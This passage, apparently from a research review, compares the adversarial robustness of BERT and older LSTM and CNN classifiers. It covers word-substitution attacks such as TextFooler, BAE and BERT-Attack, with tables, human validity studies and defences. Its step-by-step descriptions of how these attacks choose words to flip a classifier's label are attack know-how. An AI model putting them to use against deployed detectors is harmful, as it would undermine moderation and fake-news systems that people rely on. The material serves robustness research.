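Pretrained models were also better at detecting text unlike their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues used low confidence to flag such text, which often worked no better than chance for LSTMs and simpler models. Larger versions of BERT lost no less accuracy on unfamiliar text than smaller ones, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, did better than the larger BERT. They point out that the quantity of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. Their thirteen models included no unpretrained Transformer, so this experiment also can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

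Hendrycks and colleagues excluded adversarial examples because they considered them too remote from everyday use. Their result may not carry over to attacks, because natural shifts, unlike attacks, aren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. In the Yelp experiment, for example, replacing a random word changed the pretrained BERT's answer 0.8% of the time, while a greedy search for one harmful replacement succeeded on 52% of reviews.

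Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion about "noisy data", by which they mean training data with wrong labels. They flipped a share of the labels on film reviews, trained ten models on them and tested the models on unaltered reviews. In their summary, flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 80.4% for pretrained Transformers and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs with static embeddings. A model could be robust to wrong training labels without being robust to altered inputs, or the reverse.

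The size of their effect is also uncertain. The 80.4% given for Transformers as a group matches the appendix figure for the smaller BERT alone. Averaged over all three Transformers, accuracy in the appendix falls by 7.6 points, from 93.3% to 85.7%. The two LSTMs fall by 3.8 points on average, from 86.1% to 82.3%. On these averages, the Transformers still lose more accuracy than the LSTMs but remain more accurate even with 30% of the labels wrong.

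## Word substitution attacks on pretrained and non-pretrained models

Jin and colleagues trained BERT and older models on the same labelled data, then ran their word-substitution attack, TextFooler, separately against each one. This allows a direct comparison between BERT and the older models.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

An LSTM correctly labelled this film-review sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler begins by finding the words on which that label depends. It deletes each word $w$ in turn, submits the remaining text $X_{\setminus w}$, and calculates an importance score:

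$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in the original label $Y$. If the deletion changes the label to $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler also adds the increase in confidence in $\bar{Y}$, $F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$, to the word's score. If deleting "contrived" lowered the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6, the word would score 0.3. If the deletion instead lowered that confidence to 0.4 and raised confidence in "positive" from 0.1 to 0.6, the label would change and the word would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

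TextFooler sorts the words by score, discards very common ones such as "the" and "when", and works down the list. For each word it takes four steps.

1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours from a table of static embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. The cosine similarity must be above 0.7.
2. It drops neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
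3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and keeps those for which a separate sentence encoder finds the similarity high enough.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original text. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In the example, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully", after which the LSTM labelled the sentence positive.

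Much of the attack's strength comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

### BERT and older classifiers under TextFooler

The older classifiers were a one-layer LSTM and a convolutional network (WordCNN) with windows of three to five words. Both used GloVe vectors. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, followed by the share of the original accuracy that remained.

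| Dataset | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT | Share kept, WordCNN | Share kept, WordLSTM | Share kept, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 13.3% |
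| Fake news detection | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 16.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for BERT on Yelp, 95.6% and 6.8%.)

BERT had the highest accuracy under attack on all five datasets, as the weaker form of the claim predicts. It also kept the largest share of its clean accuracy on all five, as the stronger form predicts. Chance could explain the result on fake news, where BERT's lead over the LSTM is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 1.7, but is unlikely to explain the results on the other four datasets.

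Jin and colleagues observe that models with higher clean accuracy are generally harder to attack. Higher clean accuracy cannot be the main reason for BERT's lead, because on IMDB its accuracy was only 1.1 points above the LSTM's before the attack but 13.3 points above after it. Architecture and size remain possible reasons, since Hsieh and colleagues found that BERT without pretraining also resisted synonym substitution better than an LSTM.

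Whatever its cause, the advantage would be little help to someone whose classifier is under attack. TextFooler made BERT misclassify 80% of the fake news examples and 93% of the Yelp examples it had originally classified correctly.

TextFooler did need more queries to attack BERT. On IMDB, it used an average of 1,134 queries per text against BERT, 666 against the LSTM and 524 against the WordCNN. On the other four datasets, BERT required about 31% or 32% more queries than the LSTM. Failed attempts may account for part of this difference, because TextFooler tries every eligible word before it stops, and it failed more often against BERT. It also had to change more of the text to fool BERT, replacing 6.1% of the words on IMDB compared with 5.1% for the LSTM.

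### The exception on entailment

BERT had no such lead on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the entailment task. TextFooler reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% for BERT and from 86.5% to 5.1% for ESIM, an older LSTM-based model. ESIM kept 5.9% of its clean accuracy and BERT kept 4.5%, but a gap this small could be due to chance. On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset with more varied text, BERT was slightly ahead, with 9.6% accuracy under attack compared with 7.7% for ESIM.

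Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a clearer case of the same exception. They compared BERT with an LSTM that used GloVe vectors. Every attack used the same list of at most five substitutes per word and could change up to a quarter of the words. TextFooler changes one text step by step, while SemPSO searches the possible substitutions with a group of altered texts. Their own method, PDP, keeps several promising texts at each step and extends all of them.

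| Attack success rate | MR, LSTM | MR, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, BERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 55.0% | 33.8% | 85.4% | 71.4% | 59.2% | 63.6% |
| SemPSO | 72.3% | 60.7% | 94.7% | 87.1% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| PDP | 74.4% | 65.0% | 98.9% | 89.9% | 76.4% | 84.5% |

All three attacks fooled BERT less often than the LSTM on film reviews but more often on SNLI. BERT's advantage also depended on how the attack searched for substitutions. On MR, it was 21 points under TextFooler but only 9 under PDP, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from harmful substitutions that TextFooler missed.

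Since even PDP may miss some harmful substitutions, Yang and colleagues also tested every possible combination of a few substitutions. If a text has $n$ words and at most $v$ substitutes for each, the number of ways to change exactly $r$ words is at most

$$\binom{n}{r} v^r$$

A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word can have four words changed in about three million ways. Testing every combination is feasible for short texts. The table shows the share of about 200 test texts on which no combination changed the model's answer.

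| Words changed, at most | MR, LSTM | MR, BERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 80.0% | 43.1% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 60.0% | 23.1% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 43.5% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 6.4% |

Within these lists of substitutes, a weak search cannot explain BERT's advantage on MR or its disadvantage on SNLI. On IMDB, no change of up to three words fooled BERT on 61.5% of texts or the LSTM on 54.5%, but with so few texts, this gap could be due to chance. Proving BERT's robustness to these changes took nearly two hours per text on average.

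One possible reason for the SNLI result, which neither experiment tested, is that small changes in meaning matter more in entailment. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a model should change its answer after this substitution. A model that responds to such differences may appear less robust on SNLI than one that does not.

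Yang and colleagues also measured how common harmful substitutions are. They altered each text at random 5,000 times, changing up to a quarter of its words, and recorded how often the model's answer stayed correct. By a standard inequality, an estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs

$$N > \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples, or about 4,800 for their choices of $\epsilon = 0.025$ and $\delta = 0.005$. On MR, 91.0% of texts had a correct answer more than nine times in ten with BERT, compared with 79.2% with the LSTM. They report that BERT did better on this measure on all three datasets, including SNLI. A model can therefore be better at withstanding random synonyms and worse at withstanding the most harmful ones.

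### Texts made to fool another model

A fixed test set built from attacks on older models would greatly overstate BERT's robustness. Jin and colleagues took the IMDB texts that had fooled one model and gave them to the others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the texts made against the WordCNN and 87.9% of those made against the LSTM, close to its clean accuracy of 90.9%. A direct attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%.

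The way TextFooler works helps explain the difference. It stops as soon as a replacement changes the target model's label, and if several replacements would, it picks the one most similar to the original. The resulting text may be only just across the target's decision boundary, and another model's boundary is likely to be somewhere else.

Older models look robust on texts made against another model for the same reason. The LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the texts made against BERT, but its accuracy fell to 0.3% when it was attacked directly. Testing on texts made against another model can also understate real differences between models. BERT's accuracy was 5.3 points higher than the LSTM's on texts made against the WordCNN, but 13.3 points higher under direct attack.

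Altered texts carried over more often on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 67.7% on texts made against InferSent, another older model, and 59.3% on those made against ESIM. Jin and colleagues write that texts made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best, but their table supports this in only one of four possible comparisons. Chen, Ji and Evans, in *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, also found BERT harder to fool than an LSTM. Their genetic attack repeatedly combines and modifies altered texts, and at most about 10% of these texts carried over between the two models.

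These low rates apply to texts that were not designed to transfer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that is designed to transfer and sends very few queries to its target. On IMDB, its success rate was close to 100% against BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, so a pretrained encoder gave little protection even with so few queries.

### Retraining on the altered texts

A developer can also run TextFooler on their own model and train on the results. Jin and colleagues collected altered training texts that had fooled BERT, added them to the training data with their original labels, and retrained the model. When they attacked it again, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. On MR, TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. These gains are small, given that the model had been trained on examples from the same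 attack.

### BAE: substitutes from a masked BERT

TextFooler takes its candidates from a fixed table, which can produce odd results because many words have more than one meaning. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", the candidates might include "broke". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead hides the word and uses a pretrained BERT to fill the gap, which might give "terrible". This BERT only supplies candidates and is separate from the classifier under attack.

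If "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad", which fits the grammar but reverses the opinion. BAE therefore removes candidates if a sentence encoder scores the altered text below 0.8 for similarity to the original, and it also checks the part of speech of replacements. Like TextFooler, it deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then attacks the most important words first.

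BAE can also insert words. It changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which a fine-tuned BERT labelled negative. The strongest version of BAE replaces a word and then inserts another beside it.

The table shows accuracy under attack for WordLSTM, WordCNN and BERT, in that order. MPQA contains short phrases that express opinions. The task in Subj is to decide whether a sentence is subjective, and the task in TREC is to classify questions by type.

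| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE, replace only | BAE, replace and insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 81.2 / 76.7 / 85.3 | 25.5 / 21.2 / 30.7 | 24.2 / 20.8 / 44.1 | 7.5 / 7.9 / 19.2 |
| MPQA | 89.4 / 89.1 / 90.7 | 48.5 / 48.8 / 36.2 | 45.7 / 44.4 / 43.9 | 25.6 / 27.8 / 24.3 |
| Subj | 91.9 / 91.3 / 97.0 | 58.5 / 58.9 / 69.5 | 50.2 / 51.0 / 77.2 | 29.0 / 31.1 / 58.5 |
| TREC | 90.2 / 93.2 / 97.6 | 42.4 / 47.6 / 42.8 | 32.4 / 29.6 / 37.2 | 11.8 / 8.4 / 20.2 |

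Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that BERT is more robust than the two older models, possibly because of its size and pretraining. Against the strongest version of BAE, this holds on every one of their seven datasets except MPQA, where BERT also did 12 points worse than both older models under TextFooler. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, BERT finished one point below the LSTM under TextFooler after starting 8 and 10 points above it. All figures for these two datasets are whole numbers, which suggests test sets of about 100 texts, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful. But the loss of BERT's initial lead still conflicts with the results of Jin and colleagues, who found BERT ahead on Yelp.

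The effect of the substitutes' source also depended on the model. When limited to replacing words, BAE was stronger than TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests on the two older models but weaker in six of seven tests on BERT. As a result, BERT's lead over the LSTM on MR was 5 points under TextFooler and 20 under BAE.

Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that shared parameters are responsible. The BERT that proposes words and the BERT classifier had identical weights before fine-tuning. A word that the proposing model scores as a good fit may therefore barely alter the classifier's internal vectors, and so be unlikely to change the label. If they are right, attacks that use BERT to propose words will make BERT classifiers look more robust than they are.

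### BERT-Attack: the same idea with a different result

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also uses BERT to propose replacement words, but without masking the original word. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", nothing in the remaining words favours "cat" over "dog". Leaving "cat" in the input keeps BERT's suggestions closer to the original meaning. One pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. For words that BERT's tokenisation splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and ranks them by how likely they are under BERT. On sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

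BERT-Attack switched a fine-tuned BERT's prediction on a long film review from negative to positive by changing only "story" to "plot". On IMDB, the attack was stronger than TextFooler and needed fewer queries per text (454 instead of 1,134). The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy under TextFooler | BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by BERT-Attack |
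|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| Fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% |

The comparison with older models does not fit the shared-parameter explanation. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 10.2%, 1.2 points below BERT's, whereas TextFooler had reduced the accuracy of the same kind of LSTM to 0.3%, 13.3 points below BERT's. Replacing the fixed table with BERT's suggestions thus nearly eliminated BERT's lead on IMDB, but it generally widened the lead in the BAE experiments. On Yelp, BERT-Attack reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 1.1%, and BERT's lead of 4 points was about the same as under TextFooler.

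BAE and BERT-Attack give BERT different inputs when it proposes substitutions and filter its suggestions differently, so neither result isolates the effect of shared parameters. A cleaner test would replace only the proposing BERT with an unrelated pretrained model and keep every other setting fixed.

The larger BERT, with three times as many weights, did little better than the smaller one. Its accuracy fell to 12.4% on IMDB and 8.2% on Yelp. On MultiNLI, its accuracy fell to 13.2% and ESIM's to 9.6%. However, BERT-Attack had to change 21.7% of the words to fool ESIM and only 7.4% to fool the larger BERT. The larger BERT was therefore more robust than ESIM by accuracy, but less robust by the share of words changed.

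Altered texts also transferred better between related models. The smaller BERT scored 83% on IMDB texts altered to fool the LSTM but 71% on those altered to fool the larger BERT. On MultiNLI, it scored 60% on texts altered to fool ESIM and 45% on those altered to fool the larger BERT. Retraining helped more than it had with TextFooler. On MultiNLI, it raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 23.1%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point.

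### A reversed result in Arabic

In Arabic, by contrast, BERT models have been less robust than older models. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, attacked fine-tuned BERT models, a WordCNN and a WordLSTM with substitutes proposed by a masked BERT. The BERT models were the easiest to fool, both when attacked directly and when given adversarial texts made for other models. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, report that on one of the datasets the two older models lost almost 5% of accuracy under the attack, while AraBERT, a BERT pretrained on Arabic, lost 26.93%.

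The substitutes in that study came from AraBERT, so if the shared-parameter explanation is right, AraBERT should have been affected least. In their own experiments, which fit the explanation better, Alajmi and colleagues used substitutes from AraBERT to attack five pretrained models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. AraBERT lost 13 points, while the other four lost between 24 and 44.

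They also tried replacing conjunctions with others of similar meaning, and the ranking changed completely. AraBERT lost the most, falling from 94% to 36%. MARBERT, whose pretraining text includes dialects and tweets, fell only from 99% to 97.5%, although it had lost 39 points in the attack that used AraBERT to choose words. Results can thus differ more between pretrained encoders and between attacks than they do between BERT and older models in most English experiments.

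### Attacks published in 2026

BERT is still somewhat harder to fool than the older models under recent attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, another genetic attack. On MR, it left the WordCNN with 5.8% accuracy, the LSTM with 7.0% and BERT with 19.5%. BERT kept 23% of its clean accuracy, compared with 8% and 9% for the older models.

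GAversary was much less effective on AG News, where accuracy under attack was 56.9% for the WordCNN, 62.1% for the LSTM and 73.2% for BERT. Singh and colleagues also ran A2T, which uses gradients to find important words. On AG News, BERT had the highest accuracy under A2T, 82.9%, but kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than the WordCNN (87% versus 90%), so this result supports only the weaker form of the claim.

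Other recent work assumes an attacker who sees only the label and can make few queries. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, search for a small set of words that holds the label in place. For a set $S$, they estimate

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a version that keeps the words in $S$ but disturbs others at random. In one review fragment, keeping "great" and "character" was enough to keep the label stable, so the attack concentrates on replacing those words. The table gives its success rates with 100 queries per text. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Qwen2.5 here has 1.5 billion weights. "Zero-shot" means that the model received instructions but no training on the task.

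| Dataset | WordLSTM | BERT | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 16.8% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| Yahoo | 42.3% | 39.7% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 93.5% |
| MR | 50.6% | 47.5% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 44.1% |
| Amazon | 18.6% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 6.5% | 21.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 37.8% | 30.6% | 32.4% | 29.6% | 52.6% |

Attacks succeeded less often against BERT than against the LSTM on all five datasets, by 3 to 7 points. DistilBERT, though smaller, did better than BERT on four of them. Pretraining alone did not guarantee robustness, since the zero-shot Qwen2.5 was easier to fool than the LSTM on three datasets. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 lowered the attack success rate on all five.

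These rates are low partly because the attack changed few words, about 6% on MR. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed larger changes in *LBA*. Their attack replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then uses its remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. The limit on changes made a large difference for two older attacks tested in both papers, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack. With 100 queries per text, they fooled BERT on about 37% of MR texts in Liang and colleagues' experiments, changing about 5% of the words. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, they fooled it on 93.6% and changed about 17% of the words.

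TextFooler does poorly when it is limited to few queries, even though it has access to confidence scores. Guo and colleagues found that it fooled BERT on 13.7% of MR texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. Their own attack, LBA, succeeded on 90.7% with 50 queries, but not all of its successes were valid. When volunteers labeled 50 MR texts that LBA altered using up to 100 queries, their labels matched the originals only 70.4% of the time.

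They also ran LBA on three large language models, with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp. On MR it fooled LLaMA 2 on 89.6% of texts, Vicuna on 96.6% and GPT-4o on 71.7%, so only GPT-4o was clearly more robust than BERT. On Yelp all three were clearly more robust, with success rates of 63.1% for LLaMA 2, 74.7% for Vicuna and 50.7% for GPT-4o, compared with 97.1% for BERT.

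## Whether substituted words keep the meaning

Success rates for word-substitution attacks are valid only if the substitutions leave the correct label unchanged. Morris and colleagues show how this can fail in a random sample of TextFooler's output. When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review calling a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", BERT switched from negative to positive. The new sentence is more favorable to the film, so the new label may be correct. In another review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English but still praise, so BERT was wrong to switch to negative. If most successful attacks resemble the first example, BERT is much more robust than its accuracy under attack suggests.

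### From single words to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that almost no successful attacks preserve meaning. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on short Yelp reviews, then ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Their argument has four premises:

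1. A successful attack is valid only if the altered text means the same as the original.
2. A substitution preserves meaning if crowd workers, on average, at least "somewhat agree" that it does.
3. An altered text preserves meaning only if every substitution in it does.
4. Whether one substitution preserves meaning does not depend on the others in the same text.

To apply the second premise, they showed workers 100 substitutions from each attack, with the changed word highlighted in a short text fragment. Five workers rated whether each substitution preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 is "somewhat agree". Ten workers also rated each of another 100 word pairs per attack without context.

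| Attack | Average score, words alone | Average score, in context | Scored above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The last two premises turn these scores into an estimate for whole texts. If $q$ is the share of substitutions that preserve meaning and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

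$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Only attacks with very few changes therefore add much to the sum, which is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

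Substitutions in the same text are not independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, partly because readers may reject a text with several changes even if each would pass alone. But the estimate would be too low if some texts have good synonyms for most of their words and others for almost none. If substitutions were valid 48% of the time in half of all texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%. In the extreme case, where the substitutions in a text are either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of attacks would be valid if they all changed the same number of words. The 96% figure therefore depends on independence, but the error would have to be much larger for most of TextFooler's attacks to be valid by this standard.

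Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, help explain the low scores. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which is right for a travel agent's advice but wrong for "I highly recommend it" in a film review. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made against BERT on AG News. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. They used software to identify each word's sense, and its mistakes could affect these shares. In Hauser and colleagues' study, PWWS's ratings also fell by more than a point when workers saw the context, as one would expect if it often picks the wrong sense.

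The sentence encoders that attackers use to filter candidates miss many of these mistakes. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the encoder's scores for similarity to the original were about as high as when they used synonyms.

### Defending BERT with similar substitutions

Hauser and colleagues also suspected that the attacks work by feeding BERT unfamiliar words. The words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. They therefore trained BERT on similar substitutions. For each training text, they used gradients to find the 40% of words that mattered most and replaced each one with a word whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5. They picked the replacement at random, with probability proportional to one minus the similarity, because attacks also favour less similar candidates.

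A second step, post-processing, runs when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of the input, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (excluding very common ones), adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies and returns the label with the highest total. The table gives attack success rates on AG News, then Yelp. For this test, PWWS and BERT-Attack also had to keep the similarity between the old and new word above 0.5, as TextFooler already did.

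| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.0% / 90.5% | 16.4% / 33.3% | 20.7% / 49.5% |
| Trained on substitutions | 52.4% / 29.8% | 10.7% / 10.5% | 18.6% / 16.5% |
| With post-processing as well | 3.9% / 4.4% | 2.6% / 2.5% | 3.7% / 4.9% |

The two steps together lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. However, the added similarity limit accounted for much of the drop in success for two of the attacks. Without it, BERT-Attack fooled ordinary BERT on 79.4% of AG News texts, and PWWS fooled it on 65.0%.

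The success rates below 5% probably overstate the protection, because the attacks searched for errors in the classifier without post-processing, and Hauser and colleagues applied post-processing only afterward. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, but they did not test such an attack. Almost any further change to the text can undo an attack that only just crossed a decision boundary. For example, blanking out a random 5% of the words reversed about 63% of the attacks on AG News.

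A successful defence does not prove that the substitutions changed the meaning of the texts, because a model could learn to handle genuine synonyms in the same way.

### Why TextFooler's own raters approved

Jin and colleagues had judged TextFooler much more favourably. They took 100 altered film-review sentences from MR and 100 altered entailment examples from SNLI, and gave each task to two native English speakers. The judges first labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges then compared each altered text with its original and rated it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

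Both sets of results can be correct because the raters judged different things. The average film-review sentence in MR has 20 words, and TextFooler changed about three of them. Someone comparing the two versions sees about 17 identical words and may well call them similar, while someone comparing only "great" and "gargantuan" will not. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to rate sentences that share many words as similar, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked raters whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", and got much lower scores.

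In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people both kinds of question about sentiment texts that nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT. The table compares the four studies. Its last column converts each score to a scale from 0 to 1, which is only a rough guide because the answer options differed.

| Study | What raters judged | TextFooler's score | From 0 to 1 |
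|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the whole text is similar (3 options) | 0.91 (MR), 0.86 (SNLI) | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the text's meaning (1–5) | 3.28 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning (1–4) | 2.47 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one change preserves a fragment's meaning (1–7) | 3.47 | 0.41 |

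A sentiment classifier, however, only has to get the sentiment right. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the correct label to 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 88.8% of unaltered texts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose that raters make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, and that a share $f$ of the altered texts has really changed sentiment. The expected agreement with the original label is then

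$$0.888\,(1-f) + 0.112\,f$$

Setting this equal to 0.859 gives an $f$ of about 4% for TextFooler. The same calculation gives 18% for PWWS, 23% for BERT-Attack and 43% for BAE. These estimates are rough, since strange wording can confuse raters without changing the sentiment.

Most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment therefore seem to be real errors on badly worded text. Hauser and colleagues' first premise is stricter than sentiment classification requires, because a text can change its meaning and keep its label. Their criticism applies better to BAE, and to tasks such as entailment, where a small change in meaning can alter the right answer.

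The bad wording also matters if the attacker has to deceive human readers. Participants thought a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants wrote such attacks by hand, changing words in film reviews until a model gave the wrong label, under strict instructions to keep the texts valid. They needed only 10.9 queries on average, but in most comparisons their texts were not significantly more natural than those of automated attacks.

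### Tighter limits on similarity

An attack can usually achieve a higher success rate by accepting worse text, so a comparison of attacks needs to hold either success rate or text quality fixed. *Elephant in the Room* adjusts each attack until the classifier's accuracy falls to a chosen level, then compares the altered texts on similarity, fluency and whether they keep their label. When the attacks lowered an LSTM's accuracy on short Yelp reviews to around 75%, TextFooler's texts had an average similarity of 0.84 to the originals, compared with 0.38 for HotFlip, the gradient-based attack.

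Crowd workers also judged whether each altered text was a good paraphrase, how natural it was and what sentiment it expressed. TextFooler generally did best. The paper concludes that all the attacks in some sense "cheat" by reversing the text's sentiment, but it also reports that agreement on sentiment rose for TextFooler and HotFlip as the attacks became stronger.

Morris and colleagues instead set a minimum quality for substitutions. They asked crowd workers whether word pairs and altered texts at different levels of similarity kept the same meaning, and chose the levels at which workers agreed, on average, that they did. The resulting minimum cosine similarity was 0.9 between words and 0.98 between texts. They added these limits and a grammar checker to TextFooler and ran the new version, TFAdjusted, on BERT. The table gives attack success rates.

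| Attack on BERT | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

The average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5 on MR, and to about 4 on IMDB and Yelp. The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate the most, while removing the grammar checker hardly changed it.

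TFAdjusted probably underestimates how often valid substitutions can fool BERT, because its strict similarity limits also exclude some good ones. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted a number of substitutions that scored below these limits. Chiang and Lee add that requiring high word similarity favours changes of word form, such as "recommends" to "recommend", over true synonyms. These changes are often ungrammatical, and the grammar checker misses many of them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker found an average of only 0.97 errors.

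A less drastic correction also has a large effect. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not with the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser and colleagues kept the same similarity limits but compared every version with the original. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

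### What invalid examples do to BERT's lead

Invalid examples could also distort the comparison between BERT and older models if they are more common among the attacks on one than on the other. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM on all five classification datasets, and the texts altered to fool BERT were less similar to the originals.

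| Dataset | Words changed, LSTM | Words changed, BERT | Similarity, LSTM | Similarity, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.9% | 16.7% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 5.1% | 6.1% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Yelp | 10.6% | 13.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
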